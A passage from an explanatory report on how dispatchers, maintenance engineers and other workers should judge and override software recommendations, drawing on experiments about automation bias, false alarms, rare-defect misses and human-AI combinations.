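The Portland flight helps explain why sketching might still make people think harder about the forecast. Pilots who drew a route north of the storm had to decide at one point whether to turn towards the destination or stay north for another leg. To decide, they zoomed in and saw that the earlier turn passed near the storm's forecast position. Some then wondered aloud what would happen if the storm moved further north, and six of the ten chose a wider detour. Most of the pilots with a computer-generated route looked at it on a map of the whole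 country and thought it was fine. They were right, since all the northern routes were reasonable, but the two groups differed in whether they had considered that the forecast might be wrong.

Smith and colleagues reject "overreliance" as an explanation for these results and call such labels "rather shallow". The four pilots who accepted the eastern route did over-rely on the computer, but the word only describes the result. A manager who treated overreliance as the cause might tell dispatchers to look at more alternatives, which nine of these ten pilots had already done.

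*Beyond Recommendations* (Dullenkopf, Liao and colleagues, 2024) describes how a recommendation pushes pilots to reason backwards from a proposed decision. It also examines continuous support, in which the system helps pilots evaluate their surroundings throughout a normal flight so that they can reason forwards to a decision when something goes wrong. Dispatchers could do something similar by studying the weather for a region before opening the proposed routes through it.

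### The repeat with dispatchers

Pilots usually change a route in the air, while dispatchers also plan it on the ground. Layton, McCoy and colleagues (1993) therefore ran the same experiment with 27 airline dispatchers, reported in *Design of a cooperative problem-solving system for enroute flight planning*.

Smith, McCoy and Layton (1997), in *Brittleness in the Design of Cooperative Problem-Solving Systems*, drew on both groups. They concluded that a suggestion that appears while someone is still working out the problem can change how that person sees the situation and evaluates the alternatives, and that a poor suggestion can strongly influence them towards a poor decision.

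This makes it less likely that the effect is limited to pilots. But the dispatchers used the same tool as the pilots, so their results don't show what would happen with different software. Current tools draw on far more data than the one in the experiment, and a good one may suggest routes as bad as the eastern one less often. If so, dispatchers will get less practice at recognising them.

### When the software gives its reasons

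A tool could also explain why it recommends a route. The US Army Research Laboratory tested this with simulated convoys, with mixed results. *Agent Reasoning Transparency* (Wright, Chen and colleagues, 2017) describes two experiments. In the first, 60 people guided a three-vehicle convoy while watching for threats and answering messages from command. A software agent suggested 18 route changes, 6 of which were wrong. Participants had information about their current route but not about the alternative.

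| What the agent displayed | Average number of the 6 wrong suggestions accepted |
|---|---|
| The suggestion only | 3.25 |
| The suggestion and a reason | 1.14 |
| The suggestion, a reason and the age of the information | 2.65 |

When the agent gave a reason for its recommendation, people wrongly accepted about two-thirds fewer recommendations, but also showing the age of the information undid most of that gain. Wright and colleagues attribute the loss to ambiguity. If a report of a threat is several hours old, for example, the person has to decide whether the threat is still there, and accepting the agent's suggestion is an easy way to settle the question.

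Eye movements suggest that the two high numbers had different causes. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2017) concluded in *The Effect Of Agent Reasoning Transparency On Complacent Behavior* that people who saw no reasons were probably complacent, while those who saw the most information were probably overwhelmed by it. Telling the overwhelmed group to check more carefully would have given them even more to do.

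In the second experiment, participants had information about both routes. Reasons now had little effect on how often they accepted wrong suggestions, and differences between individuals mattered more. Reasons may have helped in the first experiment mainly because they were the only clue to what lay on the other route, which the display now showed directly. Seeing the weather along the alternative route may therefore help a dispatcher more than reading reasons for the recommended one.

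The convoy figures don't transfer directly to an airline, where far fewer than one suggestion in three should be wrong. Dispatchers also need to know how old a weather report is, so software shouldn't hide its age because of those figures. It is better to show how far a storm may have moved since the report. If a storm moves at 30 knots and the report is 50 minutes old, the storm may have moved 25 nautical miles. A route that passed 20 miles ahead of it on the map could now run through it.

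### How wrong the forecast would have to be

Avoiding every possible storm is also a mistake. Judging whether storms block a departure route is hard because the weather keeps changing and nobody knows for certain which pilots will fly through it (Reynolds, 2010). As a result, controllers sometimes open routes that should be closed and sometimes leave usable routes empty.

A simple calculation can help with the choice. Suppose the recommended route is quicker if a storm clears as forecast, but the flight loses time if the storm stays. A longer route avoids the storm either way. On average, the longer route takes less time when

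chance that the storm stays > minutes saved by the quicker route ÷ minutes lost if the storm blocks it.

Suppose, for illustration, that the recommended route saves 8 minutes. Whether to accept it then depends heavily on what the crew could do if the storm stayed.

| If the storm stays | Time lost | The longer route is better if the chance of this is above |
|---|---|---|
| The crew finds out early and turns away | 15 minutes | 53% |
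| The crew finds out late and goes round | 40 minutes | 20% |
| The aircraft lands elsewhere and waits | 160 minutes | 5% |

Dispatchers rarely know the exact chance that a forecast will fail, but to use the table they usually only need to know whether it is nearer 5% or 50%. They may find it even easier to ask when the crew will find out whether the forecast has failed. A route towards a storm can be sensible if the crew will see the storm on radar while they can still avoid it with a short detour.

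Fuel can rule out a route even when its average time is acceptable. A320 pilots estimate fuel use at about 6,000 pounds an hour, so a 40-minute detour needs about 4,000 pounds. If the flight carries only 2,500 pounds beyond its required reserves, the crew can't take that detour, and the dispatcher should add fuel or choose another route. Comparing average times also treats a storm as only a delay. A route that could trap an aircraft between two severe storms needs a much stricter test.

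Competent people can still disagree about which route is better. On the flight to New Orleans, the northern route was 3 minutes quicker than the southern one and used about 2% less fuel, but an isolated storm near Dallas was moving slowly northeast toward that route. Ten of the 30 pilots chose the southern route. If a late detour from the northern route would have added 40 minutes, the southern route made sense for anyone who thought the chance of needing one was above 7.5%. Smith and colleagues had no objective way to decide who was right, so a dispatcher who rejects the software's route in a case like this hasn't necessarily made an error.

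### Questions to ask about a proposed route

Smith and colleagues suggested that software display the best route on each side of a storm, because having to choose might prompt people to ask "which path is better if the forecast is wrong". They also warned that people might then consider only the routes on the screen. A dispatcher can ask the question whatever the software displays, along with several others:

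1. **What happens if the forecast is wrong?** Find the storm nearest the route and imagine it 30 miles closer, or twice the size. If that would close the route, find the last point where the crew could turn away, and check that they would have enough fuel to do it.
2. **Which weather is on the screen?** Some pilots in the experiment planned the first minutes of the flight from the forecast map without realising it. The early part of a route needs the current weather, and later parts need the forecast for the time the aircraft will get there.
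3. **What is the best route on the other side?** If the software offers only one side, relax its limits slightly and run it again. On the San Antonio flight, allowing light turbulence and light rain was enough to produce the western route.
4. **Do both routes face the same test?** If turbulence rules out the alternative, see whether a different altitude would avoid it, then look for equally serious problems on the recommended route.
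5. **What is missing from the software's data?** It may not include a runway that is about to close or a route that controllers are unlikely to approve. Truck drivers who leave a planned route sometimes do so because they know about a similar local problem.
6. **Would waiting help?** One pilot in the San Antonio case said he would rather have stayed on the ground until the weather cleared. By then he was supposedly in the air, but a dispatcher planning the flight can still delay it.

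The captain also needs the answer to the first question. "Turn west before this point if the gap is closing" is more useful to the crew than a route that doesn't mention the storms beside it, because they will see the weather develop and may have only a few minutes to act.

Asking all six questions about 20 flights, at five minutes per flight, would take 100 minutes of a shift. Most flights on a calm day don't need them. A dispatcher can ask them only about flights whose recommended route passes close to a forecast storm, even if nothing has changed since the software made the plan.

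## Deciding on a maintenance recommendation

A dispatcher sees a proposed route for every flight and can question it, but a maintenance engineer usually hears only about the parts the software flags. For each flagged part, the engineer decides whether to inspect it now, defer the work or release the aircraft. The other parts stay in service without anyone making a decision about them.

### From sensor or camera to decision

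Predictive maintenance starts with sensor readings. Suppose a hydraulic pump's pressure begins to dip for a few seconds on every flight. Software on the ground compares the readings with the pump's past behaviour and raises an alert if they differ by more than a set amount. Boeing's *Airplane Health Management* describes a service that sends such alerts before the aircraft lands, along with recommended repairs, so that staff can have the parts ready. A similar Airbus product also searches written defect reports for repeated faults and names the most likely cause.

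An alert may not mean something is broken. *Regulatory pathways to certifiable condition based maintenance solutions in aviation* (Meissner, Pohya and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes an alert, which calls for investigation, from an alarm, which calls for a repair. Some alerts are meant to save money. FAA's *Operational Authorization of Integrated Aircraft Health Management Systems* (2022) gives the example of an airline that replaces a brake with 5% of its wear remaining, although the manufacturer's alert level is 2%, because waiting would make the overhaul more expensive. An engineer can reasonably postpone that job, but not one the manufacturer requires for safety.

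A technician can inspect an engine's blades without taking the engine apart by feeding in a thin camera called a borescope. Software may then mark possible damage, rank the images or report no defect. GE Aerospace's Blade Inspection Tool guides technicians on which images to review, so technicians may never look at images it leaves out.

### What companies and regulators report

Delta began monitoring engines in 2002 and other aircraft systems in 2015, according to Ames (2025), a manager in its maintenance division. Delta later founded an alliance with Airbus to develop predictive tools. In *Keeping the fleet flying* (2024), Airbus announced plans to cover the A220 and A350 during 2025 and other manufacturers' aircraft from 2026.

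AI-assisted engine inspection is spreading too. In February 2025, GE Aerospace (2025) was sending its blade tool to more than a dozen of its own repair shops and customers. One inspection takes 1.5 hours, down from 3, according to GE Aerospace's *AI Fact Sheet*. In April 2026, GE Aerospace (2026) and the equipment maker Waygate added templates to a borescope to show inspectors the recommended view of each turbine blade. AIN's *Pratt & Whitney Adds AI to Borescope Inspections after Latest Purchase* (2026) reported that Pratt & Whitney had bought a Dutch company whose software analyses borescope video and adapts to inspectors' feedback. If inspectors habitually agree with the software, their feedback could reinforce its mistakes.

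These announcements give little idea of how often the tools are wrong. According to GE Aerospace figures reported by Aerospace Testing International, the company's software for recognising compressor damage became 33% better at detecting defects after training and produced 13.5% fewer false positives. But a 33% improvement could mean going from detecting 30% of defects to 40%, or from 72% to 96%.

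Regulators limit what the software can decide. Under FAA guidance last updated in December 2025, an airline needs authorisation to use monitoring data as its only evidence that a system is safe to fly. A certificated mechanic or repairman must decide whether it is safe. Monitoring can't replace a "required inspection item", an inspection of work that could endanger the aircraft if done badly. Meissner and colleagues, who work for the German Aerospace Center, Airbus and Delta, say current uses are limited to non-critical tasks and to preventing unexpected breakdowns. They blame slow progress partly on a lack of rules for certifying these systems on large aeroplanes.

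According to EASA (2026), a tool may need no formal qualification if someone fully and independently verifies its output, but it should have one if people rely on the output for safety without such a check. By that reasoning, a repair shop whose engineers open only the flagged images is verifying the tool's flags but relying on the tool for the images it did not flag.

### Ten thousand parts

Suppose a shop runs 10,000 parts through an inspection tool, and 50 of them are defective. The tool catches 90% of the defective parts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones.

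| | Defective | Sound | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 45 | about 498 | about 543 |
| Not flagged | 5 | about 9,452 | about 9,457 |

Only about 1 flag in 12 is correct (45 ÷ 543), even though the tool clears 95% of sound parts. There are 199 sound parts for every defective one, so a 5% error rate among them produces far more false flags than true ones.

The flags are still useful. A part taken at random has a 1 in 200 chance of being defective. A flag raises that to 1 in 12, and the absence of a flag lowers it to about 1 in 1,900. If checking a part takes 20 minutes, checking all the flagged parts takes 181 hours, or about 4 hours per defect found. Checking the unflagged parts would take about 3,150 hours, or 630 hours per defect, even if the inspector never missed one.

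The share of correct flags depends on the parts as well as on the tool:

| What changes | Flags | Share that are right | Defects not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 543 | 1 in 12 | 5 |
| Only 5 parts are defective | 504 | 1 in 112 | 0 or 1 |
| 500 parts are defective | 925 | about 1 in 2 | 50 |
| A stricter setting flags 1% of sound parts but catches only 70% of defects | 135 | about 1 in 4 | 15 |

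A good tool therefore seems unreliable when the fleet is well maintained. Engineers would probably prefer the stricter setting in the last row, because they would see a quarter as many flags and the flags would be right three times as often. But that setting would also triple the number of missed defects.

These numbers can lead engineers either to dismiss the tool's flags or to trust it whenever it raises none. An engineer who dismisses every flag will be right 11 times out of 12, and there is about an 18% chance that the next 20 flags will all be false. An engineer who never looks at an unflagged part will be right more than 99.9% of the time. Both will have plenty of experience that seems to confirm their judgment. But an engineer who dismisses half the flags without looking will leave 27 or 28 of the 50 defects in service, including the 5 that the tool missed.

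### Dismissing the flags

Dixon, Wickens and McCarley (2006), in *On The Independence of Compliance and Reliance*, tested whether false alarms do more harm than missed failures. Thirty-two students used a joystick to track a moving target while watching a gauge that left its permitted range in 40 of 80 trials. They had to detect these failures. Some had no help, some had a perfect automatic warning, and the rest had one of two poor warnings. One poor warning caught all 40 failures but gave 32 false alarms, and the other gave no false alarms but missed 32 failures.

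| Warning | Average time to respond to a failure |
|---|---|
| None | 0.82 seconds |
| Perfect | 0.42 seconds |
| Many false alarms | 1.91 seconds |
| Many misses | 0.88 seconds |

Students with the false-alarm version were also worse at telling failures from normal readings than students with no warning. They still responded to 93% of the real alarms, so they weren't just ignoring them. The delay suggests that they checked the gauge first, as an engineer should with a doubtful flag. Even so, they agreed with 35% of the false alarms.

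The false alarms also distracted these students even in trials with no alarm and no failure, when they tracked the target less accurately than students with the perfect warning. They had no reason to watch the gauge in those trials, because their system never missed a failure. Dixon and colleagues suggest that false alarms are so noticeable that people may come to distrust the whole system, even when it is silent.

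The experiment probably understates both problems for a maintenance shop. In the false-alarm version, 40 of 72 alarms were right, compared with 1 in 12 in the worked example, so an engineer has much more reason to stop responding than the students did. The students with the miss-prone version went along with only 5% of its misses, but the researchers had told them what kind of mistake to expect and showed them the result after every trial. An engineer may learn about a missed crack months later, or never. A manager who looked only at response times might choose the stricter setting to spare engineers the false alarms, without anyone noticing the extra defects it let through.

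### Rare defects are harder to see

Looking at the unflagged parts doesn't guarantee finding the five defects among them. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts Wolfe and colleagues' finding that people searching images for a target missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found the same effect in trained radiologists and US airport screeners.

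Missed targets may partly reflect lapses of attention. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) compared searches by 60 members of the public in which targets were rare (10% of images) or common (50%). They state their conclusion in the title, *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*.

Wolfe's team tried seven remedies, including making people respond more slowly and having two people search together. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only one that helped was mixing in bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also increased false alarms. Planted defects work on a related principle. More time may still help in other inspection work. Meissner and colleagues cite research by Drury in which inspectors given more time missed fewer defects but raised more false alarms.

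After a tool sorts the parts, about 8% of the flagged ones are defective, compared with 0.5% of all parts and 0.05% of the unflagged ones. If rarity makes people miss defects, an inspector should find them more reliably in the flagged pile than among unsorted parts, and least reliably in the unflagged pile.

That affects whether the tool improves inspection at all. Suppose inspectors find 90% of the defects in the parts they check. Without the tool, they would check all 10,000 parts and find 45 defects. With it, they would check only the flagged parts and find about 40 (0.9 × 45), so the tool would save some 3,150 hours but let through four or five more defects. Now suppose that, because defects are rare among the unsorted parts, inspectors find only 70% of them there but still find 90% among the flagged parts. They would then find 35 defects without the tool and about 40 with it. Both rates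 are plausible, since inspectors in studies that Meissner and colleagues review found between about 70% and 98% of visible defects, depending on conditions such as their speed and how clean and well lit the surface was.

### Opening the evidence and still missing the fault

Software that names a cause creates a different problem, because the engineer has to judge whether the explanation fits. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012), in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids*, studied this with 56 engineering students who managed a simulated life-support system. The students first trained for several hours and passed a test on the faults. When a fault occurred, such as a leaking valve, they had to find the cause and order the right repair.

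Fourteen students diagnosed every fault themselves. The other 42 had an aid that named the cause, and some versions also listed the necessary actions or carried them out once the student approved. The researchers warned these 42 students that the aid was not perfect and told them to check each diagnosis by opening the relevant readings. The aid gave 18 correct diagnoses in a row, then a wrong one.

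Eighteen of the 42 students followed the wrong diagnosis. Of the 14 without an aid, 13 diagnosed the same fault correctly. The share who followed the wrong diagnosis did not differ significantly between the three versions, so leaving the repair to the student gave no clear protection against this error.

Eleven of the 18 had opened every reading they needed to see that the diagnosis was wrong. Students who caught the error spent longer on each reading than usual. Those who missed it spent no more time than they did on the correct diagnoses.

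The aid still helped with ordinary faults. Students who used it got nearly all of them right, while those working alone got about 91% right. If 43% of people follow each wrong diagnosis, an aid improves overall accuracy as long as fewer than about a fifth of its diagnoses are wrong (0.09 ÷ 0.43). That calculation counts every mistake equally and assumes people would keep trusting an aid that failed so often, which they probably wouldn't.

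Students checked less thoroughly when a check took more work. For simple faults, they opened 98% of the necessary readings. For the hardest faults, which also required changing something in the system to see what happened, they completed 91% of the steps. Students whose aid carried out the repair skipped the most. The equivalent in a hangar is an engineer who studies a pressure graph but doesn't swap the sensor to see whether the fault moves with it.

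A second experiment, with 88 students, looked more closely at why people followed a wrong diagnosis. The researchers stopped the simulation as soon as each student had decided, and asked what the readings had shown. Eleven students had followed the aid:

- Six had not opened everything they needed.
- Four had opened everything but could not correctly report what they had seen. Three of these remembered a normal nitrogen flow when it had been much too low.
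- One knew that the readings contradicted the aid and followed it anyway, without a clear reason.

Among students who had seen the aid fail earlier, 4.5% followed the later wrong diagnosis, compared with 20.4% of those who had not. By contrast, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey found in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* that practice with missed alarms reduced omission errors but not commission errors. In the 2012 study, whether the aid had been right 5 or 20 times beforehand had no significant effect.

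### Inspectors working with AI

*Human-AI Collaborative Game Testing with Vision Language Models* (2025) studied people looking for visual defects in video games. AI assistance improved their accuracy overall, including on subtle defects, but their accuracy fell significantly when the AI described or classified an image wrongly. Detailed reference information reduced some of that harm. An engine inspector could similarly keep the manual's damage limits and example photographs beside the AI's result.

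Experienced inspectors may gain less from an AI tool than novices do. In *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, an automatic aid helped novices detect prohibited items but did not significantly improve the performance of certified screeners, who were already much better without it. The evidence that the two groups benefited differently was borderline. GE Aerospace expects its defect-recognition software to improve detection for all users, which may be right if it finds damage that experts miss. A shop can find out by comparing how well its own experienced inspectors perform with and without the tool.

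### An order of work for the engineer

The evidence above suggests the following order for a flagged part, using the hydraulic pump as an example:

1. **Check that the data are complete and belong to this part.** The FAA guidance tells airlines to identify lost data as early as possible and says they may need to go back to the manual task. If the pump's readings stopped arriving on Tuesday, the lack of an alert on Wednesday is no evidence that it is healthy.
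2. **Write down what the evidence should show, then open it.** If the pump is failing, its pressure should dip while the other pump's stays steady. For a blade, open the whole original image and a second view, as well as the area that the software marked. A written expectation gives the engineer something to compare the numbers with.
3. **Look for another cause and do the test that separates the two.** A bad sensor could produce the same dips. Comparing it with a second sensor, or swapping it, may settle the question.
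4. **Decide about this part.** "Most of these flags are false" is a reason to expect a sound pump, but it says nothing about the readings on the screen. Release the aircraft only if the evidence accounts for the flag. If it doesn't, inspect the pump, or defer the work if the rules allow it.
5. **If deferring, record when the deferral ends.** Note the alert, the readings, the reason and whether there is a confirmed defect or only a forecast. A confirmed defect must meet the conditions in the minimum equipment list. Set a latest date or number of flights, a reading that would end the deferral early, and the name of the person who will watch for it.

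The technician who does the work also needs the readings. The FAA guidance points out that the problem behind an alert may not be visible on the aircraft, so someone told only to "check pump" might find it running normally and close the job.

Engineers should also look at some parts that the software did not flag. A random sample is a poor way to find the missed defects. In the worked example, checking 100 of the 9,457 unflagged parts gives only about a 5% chance of including one of the five, and a 95% chance would require checking about 4,300. It makes more sense to start where the tool is most likely to be wrong:

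- parts that scored just below the alert level
- parts with missing readings or with dark or blurred images
- parts that differ from those the tool learned from, such as a new blade design
- parts that a pilot or technician has complained about

If 300 such parts contained three of the five missed defects, inspectors would find one for every 100 parts they checked, instead of one for every 1,900. A small random sample is still worth adding, because the tool may fail in a way nobody has thought of. Engines that are taken apart for other reasons provide another sample at little extra cost, if someone compares the workshop's findings with the software's reports.

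The engineer should then record how each case turned out. In its guidance, the FAA asks some operators to report both faults the system missed and faults it detected but a workshop could not confirm. An unconfirmed fault is not always a false alarm, since the dips in pressure might occur only in flight. If the engineer replaces the pump early and nobody tests the old one, the airline will never know whether it would have failed.

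### Missing evidence from the hangar

No airline or repair shop appears to have published how many AI flags its engineers dismissed, how many of the dismissed flags were correct, and how many defects later turned up in parts the software had passed. Without these figures, nobody outside the company can tell whether its engineers are catching the tool's mistakes. *Barriers and Facilitators to Integrating AI and XR Technologies for Aircraft Inspection* (2025) studies what helps or hinders adoption of such tools rather than how well engineers catch the tools' mistakes.

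The experiments can't replace these figures, because most lasted only a few hours, and Manzey and colleagues caution that the effects usually develop over months and years. The detection rates for human inspectors can't replace them either, because those inspectors worked without seeing an AI's verdict.

Meissner and colleagues note that the consequences of a maintenance error are often not immediately obvious, which makes it harder for people to learn from the error. A study would therefore have to follow individual parts from the software's result, through the engineer's decision, to what a workshop found months later. Airlines already hold much of this information, but often in separate records for monitoring, maintenance and repair.

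## When overriding the recommendation helps and when it hurts

The evidence on overrides is better in retail, warehousing and delivery than in aviation, because researchers have compared people's choices with the computer's in those industries. The people's choices were often worse, which suggests that adding a human reviewer doesn't always make a process safer.

### Twelve repaired and twenty-nine spoiled

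A reviewer can miss a wrong recommendation, but can also replace a right one with something worse. Suppose software makes 1,000 recommendations and 20 of them (2%) are wrong. If a reviewer corrects 60% of the wrong ones but changes 3% of the 980 right ones to wrong ones, the review corrects 12 errors and introduces about 29, so the number of wrong decisions rises from 20 to about 37.

The review can still be worthwhile if the errors it repairs cost more than the ones it introduces. Leaving aside the reviewer's time, it pays only if

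cost of an uncaught error ÷ cost of a spoiled recommendation > 29.4 ÷ 12 = 2.45.

| What changes | Repaired | Spoiled | Cost ratio above which review pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 12 | 29 | 2.5 |
| The reviewer fixes every wrong recommendation | 20 | 29 | 1.5 |
| The reviewer spoils only 1% of good recommendations | 12 | 10 | 0.8 |
| Only 0.2% of recommendations are wrong | 1.2 | 30 | 25 |

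If overriding a good recommendation is as harmful as accepting a bad one, even a reviewer who catches every error does more harm than good if they also override 3% of the good recommendations. This reviewer also becomes less useful as the software improves.

For a parcel company, a bad route and a needless change may well do equal harm, since each makes a parcel late. Reviewing 1,000 recommendations would then make 17 more parcels late, so the company would do better to send the plans out unreviewed.

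Checking for an overloaded aircraft is different because doubting a correct load sheet usually causes only a short delay while someone rechecks it. Suppose, with invented figures, that the delay costs £1,000 and damage from an uncaught overload costs £1 million. If 2% of load sheets are wrong, the review saves money when more than about 1 in 400 uncaught errors causes such damage. If only 1 load sheet in 5,000 is wrong, the reviewer delays about 250 correct sheets for every wrong one they fix, and the threshold rises to about 1 in 4. Delaying only 0.1% of correct sheets would lower it to about 1 in 120. These figures leave out the chance of a crash, which would justify many more delays.

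Overriding is riskier when the planner can rewrite the load sheet rather than only stop it, because replacing a correct weight with a wrong one creates the kind of error the check is meant to prevent. Staff should therefore need much less evidence to stop a load sheet than to change one.

### Rejecting good advice

People often reject far more than 3% of good recommendations, as the cadets and members of the public did in the West Point experiment. One cause is *algorithm aversion*. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey found in 2015 that people rely less on an algorithm after seeing it make a mistake. According to *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026), this happens even when the algorithm still outperforms the human. If a planner gets 5% of routes wrong and the software gets 2% wrong, abandoning the software after one bad route raises errors from 20 to 50 per 1,000 routes.

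Aversion to algorithms isn't universal. In other experiments, non-experts gave an algorithm's advice more weight than the same advice from a person. In 2018, Dietvorst and colleagues found that people were more willing to use an imperfect algorithm if they could modify it, even slightly. A dispatcher who can move one point on a proposed route may be less likely to reject the whole route, although each small change could make a good plan worse.

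Overwork can lead people to reject recommendations, as well as to approve them without checking them. IESE Business School reports that most managers at the fashion chain Zara were more likely to override a pricing tool when they had too many recommendations to check. Zara later gave managers clearer feedback on the revenue they had achieved, and those who had overridden the tool most often began to follow it more.

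People may also override the wrong cases. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* cites Sele and Chugunova's finding that human monitors were less likely to intervene on the least accurate recommendations. Professionals can make this mistake too. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied bail decisions and found that 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Most of the judges made overrides that were no better than random.

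### When companies blocked the overrides

A US car-parts retailer used software to flag slow-selling products for removal from particular stores, but its buyers rejected more than half of the software's choices. To test whether the buyers had useful knowledge that the software lacked, the retailer followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in others, chosen at random. The trial lasted 12 months and covered more than 30,000 products. In *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants’ Discretionary Power*, Kesavan and Kushwaha report that the overrides reduced profitability by 5.77%.

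That average combines very different results for different products. According to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021), the overrides made new products more than 23% more profitable and did harm only on mature and declining products, which made up most of the range. Kesavan and Kushwaha think the overrides helped new products because the software had no sales history for them, while the buyers could ask manufacturers which parts car dealers were already ordering.

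The online fashion retailer Zalando tested whether it could tell good overrides from bad ones in advance. Its software sets the discount on most products, and managers can replace it with a larger one. In *Human-Machine Interactions in Pricing*, Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues (2024) ranked the managers' overrides by comparing the profit margins the company forecast for the human and algorithmic prices. They took the worse half, which covered about 32,900 products, and blocked a random selection of those overrides for 15 days. Prices on the affected products rose by 30% and sales fell by 65%, but profit increased.

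A second experiment covered about 650,000 products and blocked overrides regardless of their predicted quality. This had no significant effect on profit overall, but blocking the better half of the overrides reduced profit. Zalando would therefore lose money by banning all overrides, and probably also by accepting them all.

The ranking could detect one common weakness, managers setting the same discount in every country. But each experiment lasted only about two weeks, too short to show whether higher prices would leave Zalando with unsold stock at the end of the season. The same filter would also be dangerous in load planning, because software with the wrong passenger weights would flag a planner's correct override as a mistake.

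### Workers who choose a bigger box

Some people override an instruction because it is hard to carry out. In the warehouses of the Chinese company Alibaba, software tells workers which items to pack in which box, and in what order. *Predicting human discretion to adjust algorithmic prescription* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) found that workers departed from these instructions for 5.8% of packages, and that these departures increased packing time.

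Sun and colleagues distinguish two reasons workers override the algorithm. In an *information deviation*, the worker knows something the algorithm doesn't and finds a better solution. In a *complexity deviation*, the worker can't follow the instruction exactly or doesn't want to. A manager looking only at the packing records would see a bigger box in both cases.

Sun and colleagues then changed the algorithm to predict which packages workers would move to a bigger box and adjust the instructions for those packages in advance. They compared the two versions over two weeks in 2018, with 757 workers and 782,360 packages. Among the packages that the new version targeted, the share that workers moved to a bigger box fell from 29.5% to 23.8%, and average packing time fell by 4.5%. The experiment shows that frequent overrides can reveal what to fix in the software, but it didn't test what would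 happen if Alibaba forbade them.

People can also improve a recommendation by correcting its inputs. *Introduction to the Special Issue on the Human-Algorithm Connection*, an overview in the journal *Management Science*, describes an experiment by Kesavan and colleagues (2025) at a US car-parts chain. Letting people adjust the forecasts that fed the stock algorithm raised profits by 4.92% on average. The gains were largest for products with high margins, little sales history or large suppliers.

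Similarly, a load planner can enter a group of passengers as children and let the system recalculate the load sheet. Typing a lower take-off weight over the result would leave the balance wrong.

### Drivers who leave the planned route

Delivery drivers often choose their own order of stops. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul (2025), in *Human Agency in Last Mile Delivery*, compared 54,390 courier routes in Shanghai with the quickest routes a computer could find for the same stops. Couriers chose the same next stop as the computer 47% of the time overall, 65% of the time with two packages left, and less than 30% of the time with 14 or more.

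The couriers' routes had a median predicted travel time 54% longer than the computer's, and only 6.2% matched or beat the computer's time. The couriers tended to go to the nearest stop, even if this made the rest of the trip longer.

The researchers don't know what navigation tools these couriers had, so the couriers may not have overridden a recommendation at all. The computer's routes may also look better than they would have been in practice, because their travel times came from an imperfect model, and a search for the quickest route tends to pick routes whose times the model has underestimated. The couriers' own routes took a median of 51% longer than the model predicted. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul infer that the couriers had no better information about traffic than the computer, but the model may also have missed ordinary delays.

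Drivers know things that planners often leave out. *Inverse Optimization for Routing Problems* (2023) lists good parking spots, petrol stations, and narrow or slow streets. Martínez-de-Albéniz and Krigul add that a driver may avoid a school street in the morning or visit an office when someone is likely to be there. A route that looks longer on the map can therefore be quicker or avoid a failed delivery.

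Li and Phillips studied a large soft-drink company's deliveries in Mexico and the US. Customers' ZIP codes were highly useful for predicting where crews would leave the planned sequence, which could reflect local knowledge or local habits. Crews were more likely to deviate and add distance when they had more customers to visit. This suggests that drivers need the most help with long routes.

Route changes that suit the driver can also increase fuel use and delivery time, and can conflict with the order in which staff loaded the van, according to *Preference-Aware Delivery Planning for Last-Mile Logistics* (2023). For example, a driver who reverses the route to avoid traffic may lose more time looking for parcels than the change saves.

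Software can learn some of what drivers know. In 2021 Amazon released a set of real delivery requests with the routes drivers had taken, and invited researchers to build software that could learn from those routes. Once the software accounts for a street being too narrow for the van, a driver no longer improves the plan by avoiding that street.

### People with AI against the better of the two

A person with an AI tool can do better than the person alone and still do worse than the tool alone. *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled 370 results from 106 experiments that measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, people working with AI beat people working alone by 0.64 standard deviations, but fell 0.23 standard deviations short of whichever was better alone, the people or the AI.

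When people outperformed the AI, combining the two produced better results than either alone, beating the people by an average of 0.46 standard deviations. The combination did 0.54 standard deviations worse than the AI alone when the AI was the better performer.

One research team's experiments illustrate the difference. The AI was equally accurate at both tasks.

| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
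|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |
| Identifying birds | 81% | 73% | 90% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust themselves. If so, human review is least likely to help with tasks that people do poorly, which are the tasks where a company has the strongest reason to use the software.

The researchers have since built a version that AI agents update automatically. *AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026) covers 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI again did better than people alone, by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the person or the AI working alone, by 0.35 standard deviations, but only 171 results allowed that comparison. The update excludes simple predictive models and rule-based aids, so its findings apply more to language-model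 assistants than to most load-planning or routing software.

Both analyses pool very different tasks, and neither weights errors by the harm they cause, so a less accurate combination of human and AI could still be safer.

In an experiment by Wang and colleagues (2025), people and an algorithm evaluating loan applications together did better than either alone in all four versions tested. They gained most when the people used inconsistencies in the algorithm's output to decide what to override. The 2026 update also found better results when people and AI handled different parts of a task, although this association doesn't prove that dividing the work caused the improvement.

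### Which overrides to allow

The buyers did best on new products, where they had information the software lacked. The same pattern may hold among judges. *Man and machine* (2026) describes a study of 62 judges in which some outperformed the algorithm. Adding details from the case reports, such as aggravating circumstances, helped a model predict those judges' decisions but made it worse at predicting the others'. The better judges may therefore have been better at picking out the details that mattered.

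*Introducing Human Discretion to Predictive Analytics* reports that managers at a large retailer could improve forecasts by overriding them when past data were limited or conditions were uncertain. Overrides could do harm when managers faced pressure from other people or had the wrong incentives.

A reasonable rule is to let someone override a recommendation when they can name a fact the system lacked or got wrong and explain why that fact changes the decision.

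| Job | A reason to change the recommendation | A reason that isn't enough |
|---|---|---|
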